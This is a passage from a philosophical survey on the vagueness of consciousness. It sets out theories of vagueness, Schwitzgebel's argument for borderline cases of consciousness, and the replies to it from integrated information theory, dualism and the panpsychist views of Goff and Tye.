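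Williamson therefore appeals to small differences in how people use the word. The boundary of "heap" depends on the habits of many speakers, in a way he compares to long-term weather. If a few of them had spoken slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere. Suppose the snail is number 40,000 in the row and the first conscious animal is number 39,998. With a slightly different history of English, "conscious" might have applied only from number 40,002 onwards. A biologist who now says "the snail is conscious" is right, but would have used the same words in that other history and been wrong.

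Magidor and Kearns dispute this explanation in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, describing cases in which a belief fails Williamson's condition and still seems to be knowledge. Other critics find it incredible that a word used so loosely could sort animals so precisely. Williamson's account also faces a difficulty specific to consciousness. It depends on a word's boundary moving whenever its usage changes, which is plausible for "heap". But if nature contains one conspicuous break between creatures with experience and creatures without, "conscious" would probably refer to that break even if people had spoken a little differently. Our ignorance about the snail would then need another explanation.

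Supervaluationists think that speakers have left the meaning of a vague word partly undecided. We could make "conscious" precise in many acceptable ways. The first conscious animal might be number 30,000 on one, 35,000 on another and 45,000 on a third. A sentence is true if it is true on all the acceptable ways, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "The snail is conscious" is true on the first two and false on the third, so it is neither true nor false. But "There is a first conscious animal" is true on all of them, so it is true.

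Critics object that this makes it true that some animal comes first, but not true of any particular animal that it comes first. Supervaluationists answer that a sharp boundary would require a particular animal, and their theory provides none. They also have to give up some familiar rules of reasoning. On their theory, "the snail is determinately conscious" follows from "the snail is conscious", because a sentence is true only if it is true on every way of making "conscious" precise. Classical logic would normally let us conclude that "if the snail is conscious, it is determinately conscious" is true, but on their theory it is not.

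On the usual version of supervaluationism, the snail itself is in no peculiar state. Only our description is unfinished. This may seem to make the snail's experience depend on a decision about words. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, cites David Chalmers's protest that we cannot define a mouse's experience into or out of existence. A supervaluationist can agree, since making the word more precise would change which descriptions are true of the mouse without changing the mouse. (The undecided matter might also be kind indeterminacy, in which it is unsettled which of several properties "conscious" refers to.)

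Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. On a common version, "not p" is true to degree 1 minus the degree of p, "p and q" has the lower of the two degrees, and "p or q" has the higher. "If p, then q" is completely true unless q is less true than p, in which case its degree is 1 minus the difference. Suppose that over 1,000 equal steps in the row, "this animal is conscious" goes from completely false to completely true. Then "if this animal is not conscious, the next one is not conscious either" is true to degree 0.999 at every step. These small shortfalls add up, so the chain of conditionals can lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

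This is an attractive explanation of why the paradox is persuasive, but the rules have odd results. If "the snail is conscious" is true to degree 0.5, so is "the snail is both conscious and not conscious", which looks like a contradiction. The theory also replaces one sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between sentences true to more than 0.32 and the rest. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Degrees of truth also differ from degrees of consciousness. A value of 0.5 for the snail would mean that it is only half true that the snail has any experience at all, not that its experience is faint.

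On the last theory, the indeterminacy is in the world, not in our words. If supervaluationism is right, a precise enough vocabulary could settle every question about the snail. If the world itself is vague, some question about the snail would have no settled answer in any vocabulary. This is the most literal form of the structural reading, but supervaluationism and degree theories are also compatible with that reading.

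Wright rejects an assumption behind several of these views, that a borderline case rules out both answers. He thinks a borderline matter has been left open, which is compatible with either answer. If Jones is borderline bald, you may call him bald and I may decline to, and neither of us has made a mistake. On this view, two competent biologists could know all the same facts about the snail, disagree about whether it is conscious, and both be entitled to their answers.

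### Where the borderline cases begin

Twilight is a borderline case of day, but nobody can say at which second twilight begins. There seem to be times when it is borderline whether it is borderline day. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. In the row of animals, it means there is no first borderline conscious animal, just as there seemed to be no first conscious one.

Higher-order vagueness is awkward for any theory that sorts the animals in the row into conscious, borderline and nonconscious. Anyone who rejected a single sharp line would have to accept two, one at each end of the borderline cases, and adding more categories would only add more lines.

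Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness is real, and point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Its defenders answer that people also avoid saying "I know that I know that I know", which is confusing but meaningful. Wright finds it highly plausible that marking off a buffer zone would not make a vague word precise, but questions whether that commits us to an endless hierarchy of borderline cases. On the theory in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness Is Higher-Order Vagueness*, by contrast, something is borderline exactly when it is also borderline at higher orders, so nothing is ever determinately borderline. Even if snails were borderline conscious, a zoologist could then never be right to say that they were determinately so.

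### Half-believing something

A truth value of 0.5 is easy to confuse with a credence of 0.5. A credence is how confident an observer is in a claim, while a degree of truth is supposed to belong to the claim itself. If someone flips a coin and covers it, you may have a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads, though it has already landed one way or the other. But an observer could also be certain, with a credence of 1, that "the snail is conscious" is true to degree 0.5.

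Schiffer (2003) argues that these situations call for two different kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief expresses uncertainty and should follow the laws of probability, while vagueness-related partial belief expresses being pulled both ways and does not follow those laws. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates the contrast with two coins. If both are fair and about to be flipped, you should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads and to the same degree that the second will land tails, but only to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Now suppose the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old. If you half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second is old, it seems reasonable to half-believe both. On Schiffer's view, the combined belief is as strong as the weaker of the two, so it stays at 0.5.

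Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, gives another sign of the difference. As soldiers march past in order of decreasing height, you become less confident that each new one is tall. It would be natural to say that he is less likely than the man before to be over five feet ten, but odd to say that he is less *likely* to be tall, as though there were a further fact that you could not quite see.

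If people do respond to borderline cases in this way, epistemicism faces a problem. Epistemicists think that when we are unsure whether a man is tall, we are uncertain about a hidden fact, just as we are when unsure whether he is over five feet ten. Both partial beliefs should therefore obey the same rules. Epistemicists can answer that the ordinary response is a mistake. Someone who bets against every possible boundary for "old" must lose one of the bets if people do become old, so perhaps we should give each boundary a small probability.

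Schiffer's distinction is hard to use to find out why people hesitate about animals. Suppose a zoologist half-believes that snails are conscious and half-believes that earthworms are. If these were two unrelated yes-or-no facts, she should believe to degree 0.25 that both are conscious, whereas if both were borderline, 0.5 would be reasonable. But the facts are probably related. She might be torn between a theory on which both animals are conscious and a theory on which neither is. Ordinary uncertainty would then also give 0.5, so an answer of 0.5 would not show which kind of partial belief she has.

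Schiffer's rules also have strange consequences. MacFarlane imagines two borderline tall men, Tek and the slightly shorter Tim. Suppose you believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. Under Schiffer's rules, you should then believe to degree 0.4 that both are tall, and also to degree 0.4 that Tim is tall and Tek is not. But Tim cannot be tall if Tek isn't, since Tek is taller. MacFarlane also shows that when uncertainty and vagueness mix, following some of Schiffer's rules can lead to degrees of belief that add up to 0.97 when another of the rules requires them to add up to 1.

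Wright has a deeper worry about Schiffer's attempt to explain vagueness in terms of this kind of belief. A brain disorder might cause someone to have the same attitude towards the claim that it will snow tomorrow, but that would not make the claim vague. So Schiffer has to add that the attitude must come from the person's understanding of a word in the claim. But then something about the word explains the attitude, so the attitude cannot be what makes the word vague.

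The philosopher Nicholas Smith proposes using a single kind of belief instead, with its strength equal to the expected degree of truth. If a borderline claim is true to degree 0.5, the zoologist from earlier who gave "conscious" 0.4 and "borderline" 0.3 has a belief of strength 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 that snails are conscious. The zoologist who is certain that snails are borderline and the one who is evenly divided between "yes" and "no" both have a belief of strength 0.5, so we can't tell them apart by this number.

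Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that the proposal also allows people too little disagreement. Two people who can see exactly how tall Tek is may still differ in how inclined they are to call him tall. On Smith's account they should have the same degree of belief, because "Tek is tall" has only one actual degree of truth. Keefe doubts that any theory of vagueness will yield a neat, uniform account of belief.

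### What a fully informed observer would not know

If epistemicism is true, the contrast between the epistemic and structural readings needs restating. Epistemicists think baldness lacks a sharp line in the same sense that consciousness does on the epistemic reading, so on their view this reading wouldn't identify anything special about consciousness. To restate the contrast, we have to ask what kind of ignorance is involved.

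One way to do this is to imagine an observer who knows every physical fact. She knows the state of every particle in the snail and in every other creature, and every sound and mark people have ever used to communicate.

The observer would have nothing left to learn from better measurement. The *Vagueness* entry gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, but can find out by calculating his body mass index. Similarly, the observer would know whether a certain brain signal was present in the patient's second minute of recovery. If we already knew that this signal always accompanies experience and never occurs without it, she would also know whether the patient was conscious.

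On the epistemicist view, someone who knows the position of every hair on a man's head and how everyone has used the word "bald" may still be unable to work out what boundary that usage produces. But she knows everything about the man's head, and could describe it completely without using the word "bald".

Not knowing which physical conditions go with experience is different. The observer can track every signal between the snail's neurons and still wonder whether it feels anything. More scans or clearer definitions would not help her. She seems to be missing something about the snail. Physicalists, who think that experience is entirely physical, may say that she already knows the relevant fact in physical terms and just hasn't recognised it as a fact about experience. Recognising it would still be a discovery.

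Finally, there may be no fact for her to know. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two conversations about a glass. In both, one person can see that it is between 60% and 70% full. She should say "I don't know" if asked whether it is at least 65% full, but not if asked whether it is "pretty full", because the questioner would then think she couldn't see it properly. A much better answer to the second question would be "It's around two-thirds full". She avoids "yes" and "no" there because either would mislead, not because she lacks information.

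There is a simple argument against the idea that no ignorance is involved. The snail is either conscious or not. Nobody knows that it is conscious, and nobody knows that it is not. So, whichever it is, there is something that nobody knows. Dorr points out that one can question the claim that nobody knows. If it is borderline whether the glass is pretty full, it may also be borderline whether someone who can see it knows that it is pretty full. This avoids the conclusion, but it conflicts with a principle that nearly everyone who writes about vagueness accepts, that nobody can know an indeterminate claim.

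Chin notes that people expect science to classify puzzling creatures as conscious or not, but do not expect research to discover how few hairs make a man bald. They seem to think that they are ignorant about the creatures themselves and not merely about a word. This is not strong evidence that they are right, since their expectations about consciousness may be wrong. But it is also risky to declare that a question has no answer. The *Vagueness* entry cites the old riddle of whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat, which many physicists stopped trying to answer after Ernst Mach ridiculed it as indeterminate.

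Schwitzgebel asks epistemicists whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the ground-state orbital", as applied to the electron in a hydrogen atom. On the epistemicist view, both terms have sharp boundaries, but for different reasons. The last green shade in a series is almost identical to the next one, and nothing in nature makes that spot special. If people had used "green" a little differently, the boundary would have been somewhere else, and we rarely care exactly where it is. The electron's states are discrete. Setting aside quantum superposition, the electron is either in the lowest state or not, regardless of how people use the term.

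If "conscious" is like "green", an epistemicist can accept that the row has a first conscious animal, but its difference from the animal before it is no more remarkable than the difference between two neighbouring shades. Anyone who thinks even the faintest experience is entirely different from none will find this hard to accept. If "conscious" is like "in the ground-state orbital", the line marks a real break in nature, even though the animals on either side differ by only one cell or connection.

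## The argument from a graded physical basis

If a real break runs through the row of animals, something about the animals should explain why it falls where it does. But most theories tie consciousness to features that a single extra cell or connection barely changes. This is the main objection to the epistemic reading. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Whether a system is conscious depends on its physical or functional features, such as how its neurons fire or how widely its brain shares information.
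2. These features come in degrees, so a series of tiny changes can lead from a system that is determinately not conscious to one that determinately is.
3. No change in the series stands out as the natural place for a boundary.
4. If consciousness had a sharp boundary, one of the changes would have to stand out.
5. So consciousness has no sharp boundary, and the series contains borderline cases.

Step 2 is not enough without step 3. For example, in an election between two candidates, a candidate's share of the vote comes in degrees, but winning has an exact boundary at one half because the rules set it there. Epistemicists would reject step 4 because they think a sharp boundary need not stand out.

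Schwitzgebel defends steps 2 and 3 by going through the leading theories. On Daniel Dennett's view that consciousness is "fame in the brain", a state is conscious if enough other processes, such as working memory and planning, can use it. This leaves open how many processes are enough, and for how long. Global workspace theory raises the same questions. Jellyfish and snails use nerve signals to coordinate their whole bodies, and it is unclear whether that amounts to a small workspace. Other theories tie consciousness to certain kinds of learning, such as trace conditioning, in which an animal connects two events separated by a gap in time. The gap can be longer or shorter and the learning more or less flexible, and there are even borderline cases of having a brain.

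More specific proposals about neurons have the same problem. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that consciousness goes with neurons oscillating about 40 times a second. Tye points out that they cannot have meant exactly 40, because a rate of 40.0001 would be just as plausible.

Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, applies the argument to a single developing fetus. The fetus is determinately not conscious at an early stage and determinately conscious several months later. Perkins divides the time in between into picoseconds (trillionths of a second). By classical logic, one of these is the last before the fetus becomes conscious. Asking which one seems as embarrassing as asking in which picosecond someone became old. The fastest nerve impulses travel about 120 metres per second, so in a picosecond they cover roughly the width of an atom. It is hard to see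 what could happen in a brain in that time to make the fetus conscious.

### From four options to two

Schwitzgebel sets out four possible answers to the question of which systems are conscious:

- **Eliminativism:** nothing is conscious, perhaps because the concept of consciousness contains false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial.
- **Panpsychism:** everything is conscious, including electrons.
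- **Saltation:** some systems are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them.
- **Indeterminacy:** some systems are conscious and others are not, with borderline cases between them.

No other answer is possible. Schwitzgebel's *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), an earlier version of the argument, listed the view that only humans are determinately conscious and left out eliminativism. The later list is better, because someone who thinks that only humans are conscious still has to say whether consciousness began at a sharp line among our ancestors.

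Even if every particle is conscious, as some panpsychists hold, there is still a boundary question about which combinations of particles are conscious. If one electron is conscious, is every pair of electrons also a conscious system, or even every set of particles, however scattered? If so, each particle in your body belongs to perhaps 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Otherwise, there must be a line between the conscious combinations and the rest, and this line is again either sharp or vague.

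Eliminativists face a similar choice. Even if nothing has consciousness in the sense they reject, something distinguishes the pain of a pinch from the release of growth hormone. Schwitzgebel calls the most scientifically useful distinguishing property "quasi-consciousness" and asks whether it has borderline cases. This changes the subject, but eliminativists can hardly object, since they have no sharp consciousness in the original sense to defend. So almost everyone has to choose between saltation and indeterminacy.

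### A jump that ought to be visible

A sharp line could separate systems with no experience from systems with a lot of it, or from systems with hardly any. Schwitzgebel argues against both possibilities.

If consciousness appears all at once, it resembles water freezing or an overloaded beam snapping, where the cause builds up gradually and then produces a sudden, large change. In such cases many properties change together. Once water freezes, for example, you can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness appeared like this, we would expect memory, attention, planning and brain activity to change at the same moment.

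Schwitzgebel argues that we find no sharp break in brains or abilities that would mark where consciousness begins. Much changes quickly when someone wakes up, but experience doesn't generally begin then, because people dream. It doesn't seem to begin with REM sleep either, since people woken from other stages often report dreams too. Under anaesthesia, different brain networks change at different times. Animal species don't divide neatly into those with all the relevant abilities and those with none. No single moment stands out in the development of a fetus, and birth itself is a gradual process.

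Some transitions are abrupt, such as the sudden spread of brain activity that some researchers associate with noticing a faint image. Tye thinks that if consciousness is all-or-nothing, the brain may well have a switch for it, and suggests the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. In a case from 2014, a woman stopped responding as soon as an electrical probe stimulated her claustrum, and recovered as soon as it stopped. But another patient was still conscious after losing the use of his claustrum to an infection. Schwitzgebel can accept that the woman's change was sudden, because defenders of a sharp line have to say that *no* transition ever includes a borderline moment, and a few abrupt cases cannot establish that.

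They could say instead that consciousness always changes abruptly while little else does. Schwitzgebel thinks this view has three problems. It separates consciousness from the features that were supposed to explain it, such as information sharing, because experience could appear while those features stayed almost the same. It also separates consciousness from the evidence for it, because no test would detect even a huge change in experience. And it makes consciousness nearly *epiphenomenal* (without effects), whereas most people think that being conscious affects what they do.

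Schwitzgebel's dilemma is that a sharp, dramatic onset of consciousness should either change many other things at once, which we do not observe, or make almost no difference to anything.

One reply is that failing to observe a jump counts against one only to the extent that we would have expected to see it. Suppose a sudden onset of consciousness would visibly change many abilities at once 90% of the time, and a gradual onset never would. Then seeing no such change divides the odds of a sudden onset by ten. If a sudden onset would be visible only 20% of the time, the odds fall by just a fifth. The 20% figure may be closer to the truth for a fetus or a snail, which has few markers. Averages can also hide real jumps, as in the example of the hundred patients. So the observations are weaker evidence against saltation than they first appear, particularly for the creatures whose status is most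 in doubt.

Schwitzgebel would answer that a jump nobody could detect makes no difference. But a jump might have important effects that build up slowly. A fire can catch in a moment and take an hour to warm the house, so a thermometer upstairs would show only a smooth rise even though the fire supplies all the heat. Similarly, experience might begin suddenly but affect learning or planning only gradually over the following weeks.

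This gives defenders of a sharp line a way to avoid both halves of the dilemma, but they still need to say what changes in the brain when consciousness begins. A fire visibly catches, and if consciousness is physical, its sudden onset should likewise involve a sudden change somewhere in the brain. That change would also have to be instantaneous, whereas fires, freezing water and brain processes all pass through in-between stages. An instantaneous onset would give consciousness a sharper boundary than the brain processes that produce it.

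Defenders of a sharp edge might define "consciousness-1" as beginning when a brain's workspace has 1,000 connections, "consciousness-2" when it has 1,001, and so on, and then stipulate that exactly one of these properties is real consciousness. Schwitzgebel replies that if something important changes at the number where that property begins, we should be able to find it. If nothing important changes there, it is unclear why anyone should care about that property more than about its neighbours.

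### The luminous penny

Perhaps the first conscious system has hardly any experience. That would still be definitely different from having none, just as having a penny is different from having no money. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which your visual field shrinks to a tiny grey dot and then the dot goes out. The last change is sharp, but so small that we would not expect it to affect much else. The view therefore avoids the previous objection.

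The difficulty for the Luminous Penny View is finding anything that has only a penny's worth of experience. A lizard seems too complicated, because it sees quite well. If it has any visual experience, we would expect more than a grey dot, and it would also be strange if it were conscious but had no visual experience. Ants and snails are simpler, but their senses also take in much more than the minimum. David Chalmers extended this reasoning to thermostats, which register only whether a room is too cold. Schwitzgebel concludes that the view leads either close to panpsychism or to an animal with elaborate senses but only a penny's worth of experience.

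Higher-order theories make it even harder to find a creature with only the minimum of consciousness, the "luminous penny". On these theories, such a creature would only ever have one thought about itself, perhaps "I exist". Supposing that consciousness starts with slightly more than the minimum, a "luminous nickel", doesn't help much, because this would need both a somewhat visible jump and a somewhat unlikely animal.

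The argument assumes that the richness of an animal's experience roughly matches the richness of its senses. The match is loose in humans, because your brain goes through very complicated steps to turn signals from the eyes into shapes, and you experience none of them. A lizard might have elaborate nonconscious vision and experience only a faint feeling of hunger. Schwitzgebel finds such combinations odd, but we know too little about lizards to treat that oddness as strong evidence against them.

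A creature might also have the minimum amount of experience only briefly. A fetus might have it for a few milliseconds before its experience grows richer. Adults of every species could then be either nonconscious or well above the minimum, and a search among lizards and ants would find none at the minimum. Schwitzgebel has a related doubt about temporary states, because a brain that is waking up is doing many complicated things and seems unlikely to produce exactly the minimum. But this again assumes that experience matches complexity.

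The search for an owner is therefore less damaging than it looks. A more serious problem is that even a small jump has to happen somewhere. Whether the 1,000th connection brings rich experience or only the experience of a grey dot, we can ask why the 999th did not.

### Can a graded cause have an exact threshold?

Tye gives an example of a vague condition with a sharp effect. Suppose a nightclub admits only good-looking people. Some people are borderline good-looking, but the club turns away anyone who is not definitely good-looking, so nobody is a borderline case of being in the club.

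The example works because someone at the door has to make a decision. Defenders of sharp consciousness need something in nature that likewise produces a sharp cutoff. Integrated information theory offers one candidate, and some dualists offer another.

Integrated information theory measures a system's integrated information as Φ (phi), which can take any value from zero upwards. If a system is conscious whenever Φ is greater than zero, consciousness has an exact, non-arbitrary boundary. This contradicts step 3 of the argument, because the change from zero to more than zero stands out.

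Tye objects that this version of the theory makes even a thermometer conscious, which he finds very hard to believe. Requiring a "sufficiently large" amount of integrated information would exclude thermometers but make the boundary vague again. Supporters of the theory can instead accept that a thermometer is conscious and say that it has an extremely small amount of experience. This is the Luminous Penny View, with the thermometer as an example of a system that has minimal experience. Schwitzgebel agrees that very simple systems are the right place to look for very simple experience, and describes the theory as a near cousin of panpsychism.

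The theory also includes a rule that, among overlapping systems such as a brain region and the whole brain, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose the region has a Φ of 12.00 and the whole brain 11.99. If a slight change raises the whole brain's Φ to 12.01, the whole brain becomes conscious instead of the region. A comparison like this has an exact boundary where the two values are equal, so no particular value of Φ has to serve as a threshold.

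A graded quantity can therefore settle a yes-or-no question in a principled way. But the comparison rule brings back part of Schwitzgebel's dilemma. When the whole brain overtakes the region, one conscious system replaces another, although hardly anything has changed physically. Critics can ask why such a small physical change should make such a large difference to experience. Supporters can reply that the prediction is merely surprising, and that the theory should be judged on its evidence as a whole. Either way, the case for the exact boundary depends on how credible the theory is.

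Dualists can get an exact boundary more directly. They think experience is something over and above the physical world, and many think fundamental laws of nature connect the two. Under such a law, experience might begin at exactly 1,000 connections, even if the brain has no natural break at that point.

Perkins argues that some dualists have no choice but to accept exact boundaries. What Perkins calls strong dualism holds that every fundamental property of the world is either physical or experiential, that no property is both, and that all experiential properties are fundamental. Suppose that it is also never vague whether a property is fundamental. Now take a property of the fetus, and suppose it is borderline whether the property is experiential. There are two possibilities:

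- If the property is determinately not fundamental, it is determinately not experiential, so it is not a borderline case.
- If it is determinately fundamental, it is determinately either physical or experiential. Strong dualists think that whatever is physical is determinately not experiential, and the reverse. So whichever the property is, it is determinately that, and again it is not a borderline case.

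It follows that the fetus becomes conscious at an exact picosecond. Perkins finds this deeply counterintuitive and notes that other dualists can avoid it. They might allow some properties to be borderline between physical and experiential, or add another kind of fundamental property that is neither physical nor clearly experiential. Many dualists would dislike the first idea because it blurs the distinction that defines dualism, and the second because it adds properties unknown to science.

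The law itself also looks strange. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, quotes Chalmers, himself a dualist, objecting to "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature". Chalmers also found it odd that a system with n elements could not be conscious when one with n + 1 could. Goff (2013), in *Orthodox property dualism + linguistic theory of vagueness = panpsychism*, compares such a law to one that turns a blue balloon pink whenever it contains 42% of one kind of elastic, 38% of another and 20% of a third, and has a specific thickness and diameter, exact to a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Nobody would take this to be a basic law, and we would look for a simpler one behind it.

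Dualists might answer that physics already contains unexplained numbers, such as the mass of the electron. But that mass appears in simple laws that apply everywhere, whereas a law of consciousness with a threshold in the middle of brain development would need an exact and very long description of one kind of complicated object. A simpler law would be easier to accept. Goff has no objection to a law on which experience requires at least four particles, and a law requiring Φ to exceed zero would be simple too. But laws this simple imply that consciousness extends far beyond animals, and it is hard to find an exact law that is both simple and limited to creatures with brains.

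### Running the argument in either direction

The argument so far goes from physical features to the conclusion that consciousness is vague. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony (2006) starts instead from our concept of a conscious state. He argues that if our current concept is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of several familiar theories are false. These include the identity theory, which says that experiences are physical states of the brain; functionalism, which says that a state is an experience because of its role in the whole system; and versions of dualism on which experience accompanies complex physical or functional properties.

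Tye's discussion of the 40-cycle rhythm shows how such a conditional could be true. Suppose that consciousness is a certain neural oscillation. It can't be identical to every exact frequency near 40 cycles a second, because the frequencies differ from one another. Choosing one of them would be arbitrary. So the theory must mean a rate of *roughly* 40, which has borderline cases. But if consciousness and the oscillation are the same thing, one cannot have borderline cases while the other has none. If consciousness is sharp, then, it is not that oscillation, and the same reasoning applies to any other vague feature of the brain. (An epistemicist could reply that one exact frequency is the right one, though nobody can know which.)

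The conditional does not establish that consciousness is sharp or that the theories are false. Someone convinced that consciousness is sharp can use it to reject the theories, but someone convinced that one of the theories is true can instead conclude that the concept of consciousness is vague, or that the concept is sharp but wrong. People have made such mistakes before, as when they thought life had a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel adds that people in 1500 might well have made the opposite mistake and thought that lead shaded gradually into gold.

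The conditional rules out being confident both that consciousness is sharp and that one of these theories is true. If two claims cannot both be true, a person's credences in them should add up to no more than 1. Someone who is 80% confident that consciousness is sharp should therefore be at most 20% confident that any of these theories is true. Many scientists and philosophers probably find both ideas attractive, and would have to lower their confidence in one of them.

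Which number to lower depends on the evidence for each side. The close connection between experience and the brain supports the theories, though none is established in detail. The case for sharpness rests mostly on how hard it is to conceive of a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel gives more weight to the theories, but accepts that someone strongly convinced of sharpness could use the same argument against them. Perkins makes the same point about the exact picosecond, which some readers will take as a reason to reject strong dualism and others as a discovery about fetuses.

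### Consciousness all the way down

Goff and Tye both maintain that consciousness is sharp, and they avoid a sudden beginning by moving towards panpsychism. If consciousness has always been present, it never had to appear at a particular moment.

Goff's argument is addressed to dualists who rely on zombies, which are imagined physical duplicates of people that have no experience. These dualists reason that since we can conceive of zombies, experience must be something beyond the physical. But people can fail to see connections between things they don't fully understand. If you know the shape of a sphere only as "David's favourite property", you may conceive of something that has it without being round, but you learn nothing about spheres from this. The zombie argument therefore works only if our concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is.

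Goff combines this with the view, which supervaluationists share, that vagueness arises because language leaves the exact meanings of words undecided. Anyone who understands "tall" can list ways of making it precise, such as "at least six feet" or "at least six feet one". If our concept of consciousness reveals its nature, we should be able to do the same for "conscious". But the only plausible options are functional ones, such as different amounts of information sharing, and these dualists deny that consciousness is functional, so on their view "conscious" must be sharp.

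In the Bible, God turns Lot's wife into a pillar of salt. Goff imagines God doing it by moving one particle at a time. If Lot's wife is conscious and the pillar is not, and "conscious" is sharp, then at some point the slightest movement of one particle ends her experience. This would require a law like the one about balloons, but far more intricate. Goff thinks these dualists should instead accept that the pillar is conscious. The same reasoning implies that a table is conscious, since God could slowly turn a rabbit into one, and it extends to every other large object.

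The result is unusual even for panpsychism. Most panpsychists think that particles have experience and rocks do not, but Goff's argument applies to rocks and leaves open whether electrons have experience. The argument depends on several commitments, and Goff acknowledges that a dualist could instead accept that the world itself is vague, adopt epistemicism, or look again for a flaw in the zombie argument. Anyone who finds conscious salt less believable than these options can treat the argument as a reason to take one of them. Goff replies that metaphysicians should worry no more than physicists do about what most people find believable.

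Tye defended borderline consciousness in the 1990s, but in a 2021 book he thinks that consciousness cannot be vague and that every plausible physical candidate for it is vague. If consciousness were instead something nonphysical that appeared during evolution, something new and sharp would have come into existence, without explanation, as soon as some vague physical condition was met. Tye finds this too hard to believe and concludes that the sharp element in consciousness was there from the beginning.

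Tye calls this element consciousness* ("consciousness star"). It belongs to basic particles and has no varieties. A state is conscious only if it has consciousness* and represents something, such as the colour red or a loud noise. A quark has consciousness* but represents nothing, so it is not conscious. On Tye's account, apparent borderline cases of consciousness are cases in which it is unsettled what an experience represents.

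Tye then has to explain how consciousness* gets from particles to brains but not to rocks. A group of graceful dancers is graceful as a whole only if the dancers are arranged in the right way. Tye suggests that a brain state likewise acquires consciousness* from its particles only if it is part of a global workspace. Whether a state is in the workspace can be vague, which is why Tye needs the nightclub example. Consciousness* passes to a state only when that state is *definitely* in the workspace.

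This seems to move the problem rather than solve it. If higher-order vagueness is real, there is no clear point at which states start to be definitely in the workspace. Tye could accept a hidden, exact point there, but states on either side of it would barely differ, and a physicalist who accepted such a point for consciousness itself would not need consciousness*. If Tye instead lets the transfer be vague, it can be vague whether a brain state has consciousness*, which was supposed to be sharp.

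Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*, objects to adding a new fundamental property of matter that no experiment has suggested. A commenter on the post, P.D. Magnus, also doubts that the property would rule out borderline cases. In his example, a box of particles without consciousness* arrives from deep space, and someone spills them on you, replacing some of your electrons. Losing one or two electrons with consciousness* surely wouldn't make you a zombie, but what about a thousand, or all of them? Schwitzgebel sees possible replies, such as that a single particle with consciousness* is enough, but finds them inelegant.

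Schwitzgebel's main answer to Tye's paradox is that the argument for vague consciousness is stronger than the argument for sharp consciousness. The first is about as strong as ordinary materialism, while the second starts from our failure to conceive of a borderline case, which Tye's book describes only as "prima facie evidence". A materialist can therefore accept borderline consciousness and look for another explanation of the failure. Tye replies that the failure is more than a limit of imagination. He thinks we know by reflection alone that consciousness has no borderline cases, just as we know that nothing can be red and green all over.

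## The argument that borderline consciousness is inconceivable

Tye claims that reflection alone rules out borderline consciousness, and anyone can try this out by imagining being the garden snail. You can imagine that it faintly feels the damp soil or that it feels nothing. You might look for a case in between by making the feeling fainter, but a snail with an extremely faint feeling is still determinately conscious. If you remove the feeling, you are back to a snail that feels nothing.

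The same thing happens with waking up. Schwitzgebel describes imagining a series of moments with nothing in them, then a series with something in them, and no middle ground, since "a half-something is already a something." This intuition is the main support for the view that consciousness is sharp, and even opponents of that view are drawn to it. In *Can state be half conscious* (2006), a blog post written long before the argument in the last section, Schwitzgebel saw excellent reason to expect a vague zone, because brains develop and evolve gradually, but he could not understand what an in-between state would be.

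According to Chin, the philosopher Colin McGinn thinks this failure reveals something about consciousness itself. McGinn can picture life emerging gradually, with bacteria among the borderline cases, but thinks consciousness must have begun suddenly, like a light coming on, even if it was very limited at first. Chin replies that McGinn rejects a very similar inference elsewhere. McGinn holds that nobody can conceive how a brain produces experience, but he attributes this to the limits of human understanding and does not conclude that experience is nonphysical. Those limits might also explain why nobody can conceive of a borderline experience.

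Antony accepts that the argument cannot rest on intuition alone, because opponents can deny having the intuition or deny that it is trustworthy. Antony and Simon therefore each try to explain what goes wrong when we attempt to conceive of a borderline case, and why the problem is with the idea itself rather than with our ability to conceive of it.

### A missing scale

Antony first compares "conscious" with ordinary vague words. Anyone who understands "red" knows roughly where its borderline cases lie, and can't seriously think black is one of them. Similarly, a 70-year-old couldn't be a borderline child. But the edge of consciousness could apparently be anywhere. We can imagine that only humans are conscious, that the line runs somewhere near fish, or that everything is conscious. Antony infers that people who call a fish a borderline case are relying on a materialist theory rather than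 their understanding of the word.

This comparison doesn't establish much. Chin points out that Antony never explains why every vague word must confine its borderline cases to a familiar region. People expect science to redraw the boundary of consciousness, so naturally they can imagine that boundary in many places. Similarly, "poisonous" is vague, but someone who knows no chemistry can suppose that almost any substance is a borderline poison. Antony could answer that "poisonous" still comes with a scale, how much harm a substance does, and that we know roughly where on that scale the borderline cases are. A powder that kills everyone who touches it can't be one of them, for example, whereas "conscious" seems to come with no such scale.

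A later argument relies on this difference. Antony (2008), in *Are Our Concepts conscious state and conscious creature Vague?*, gives four conditions that anyone must meet to conceive of a borderline case, and argues that we cannot meet some of them for "conscious state". The central idea is that we conceive of a borderline case by placing it in a series. To conceive of a borderline bald man, we picture a row of people who differ in how much hair they have. The bald, the borderline and the not bald all have a head and some quantity of hair, even if it is zero, and only the quantity changes along the row.

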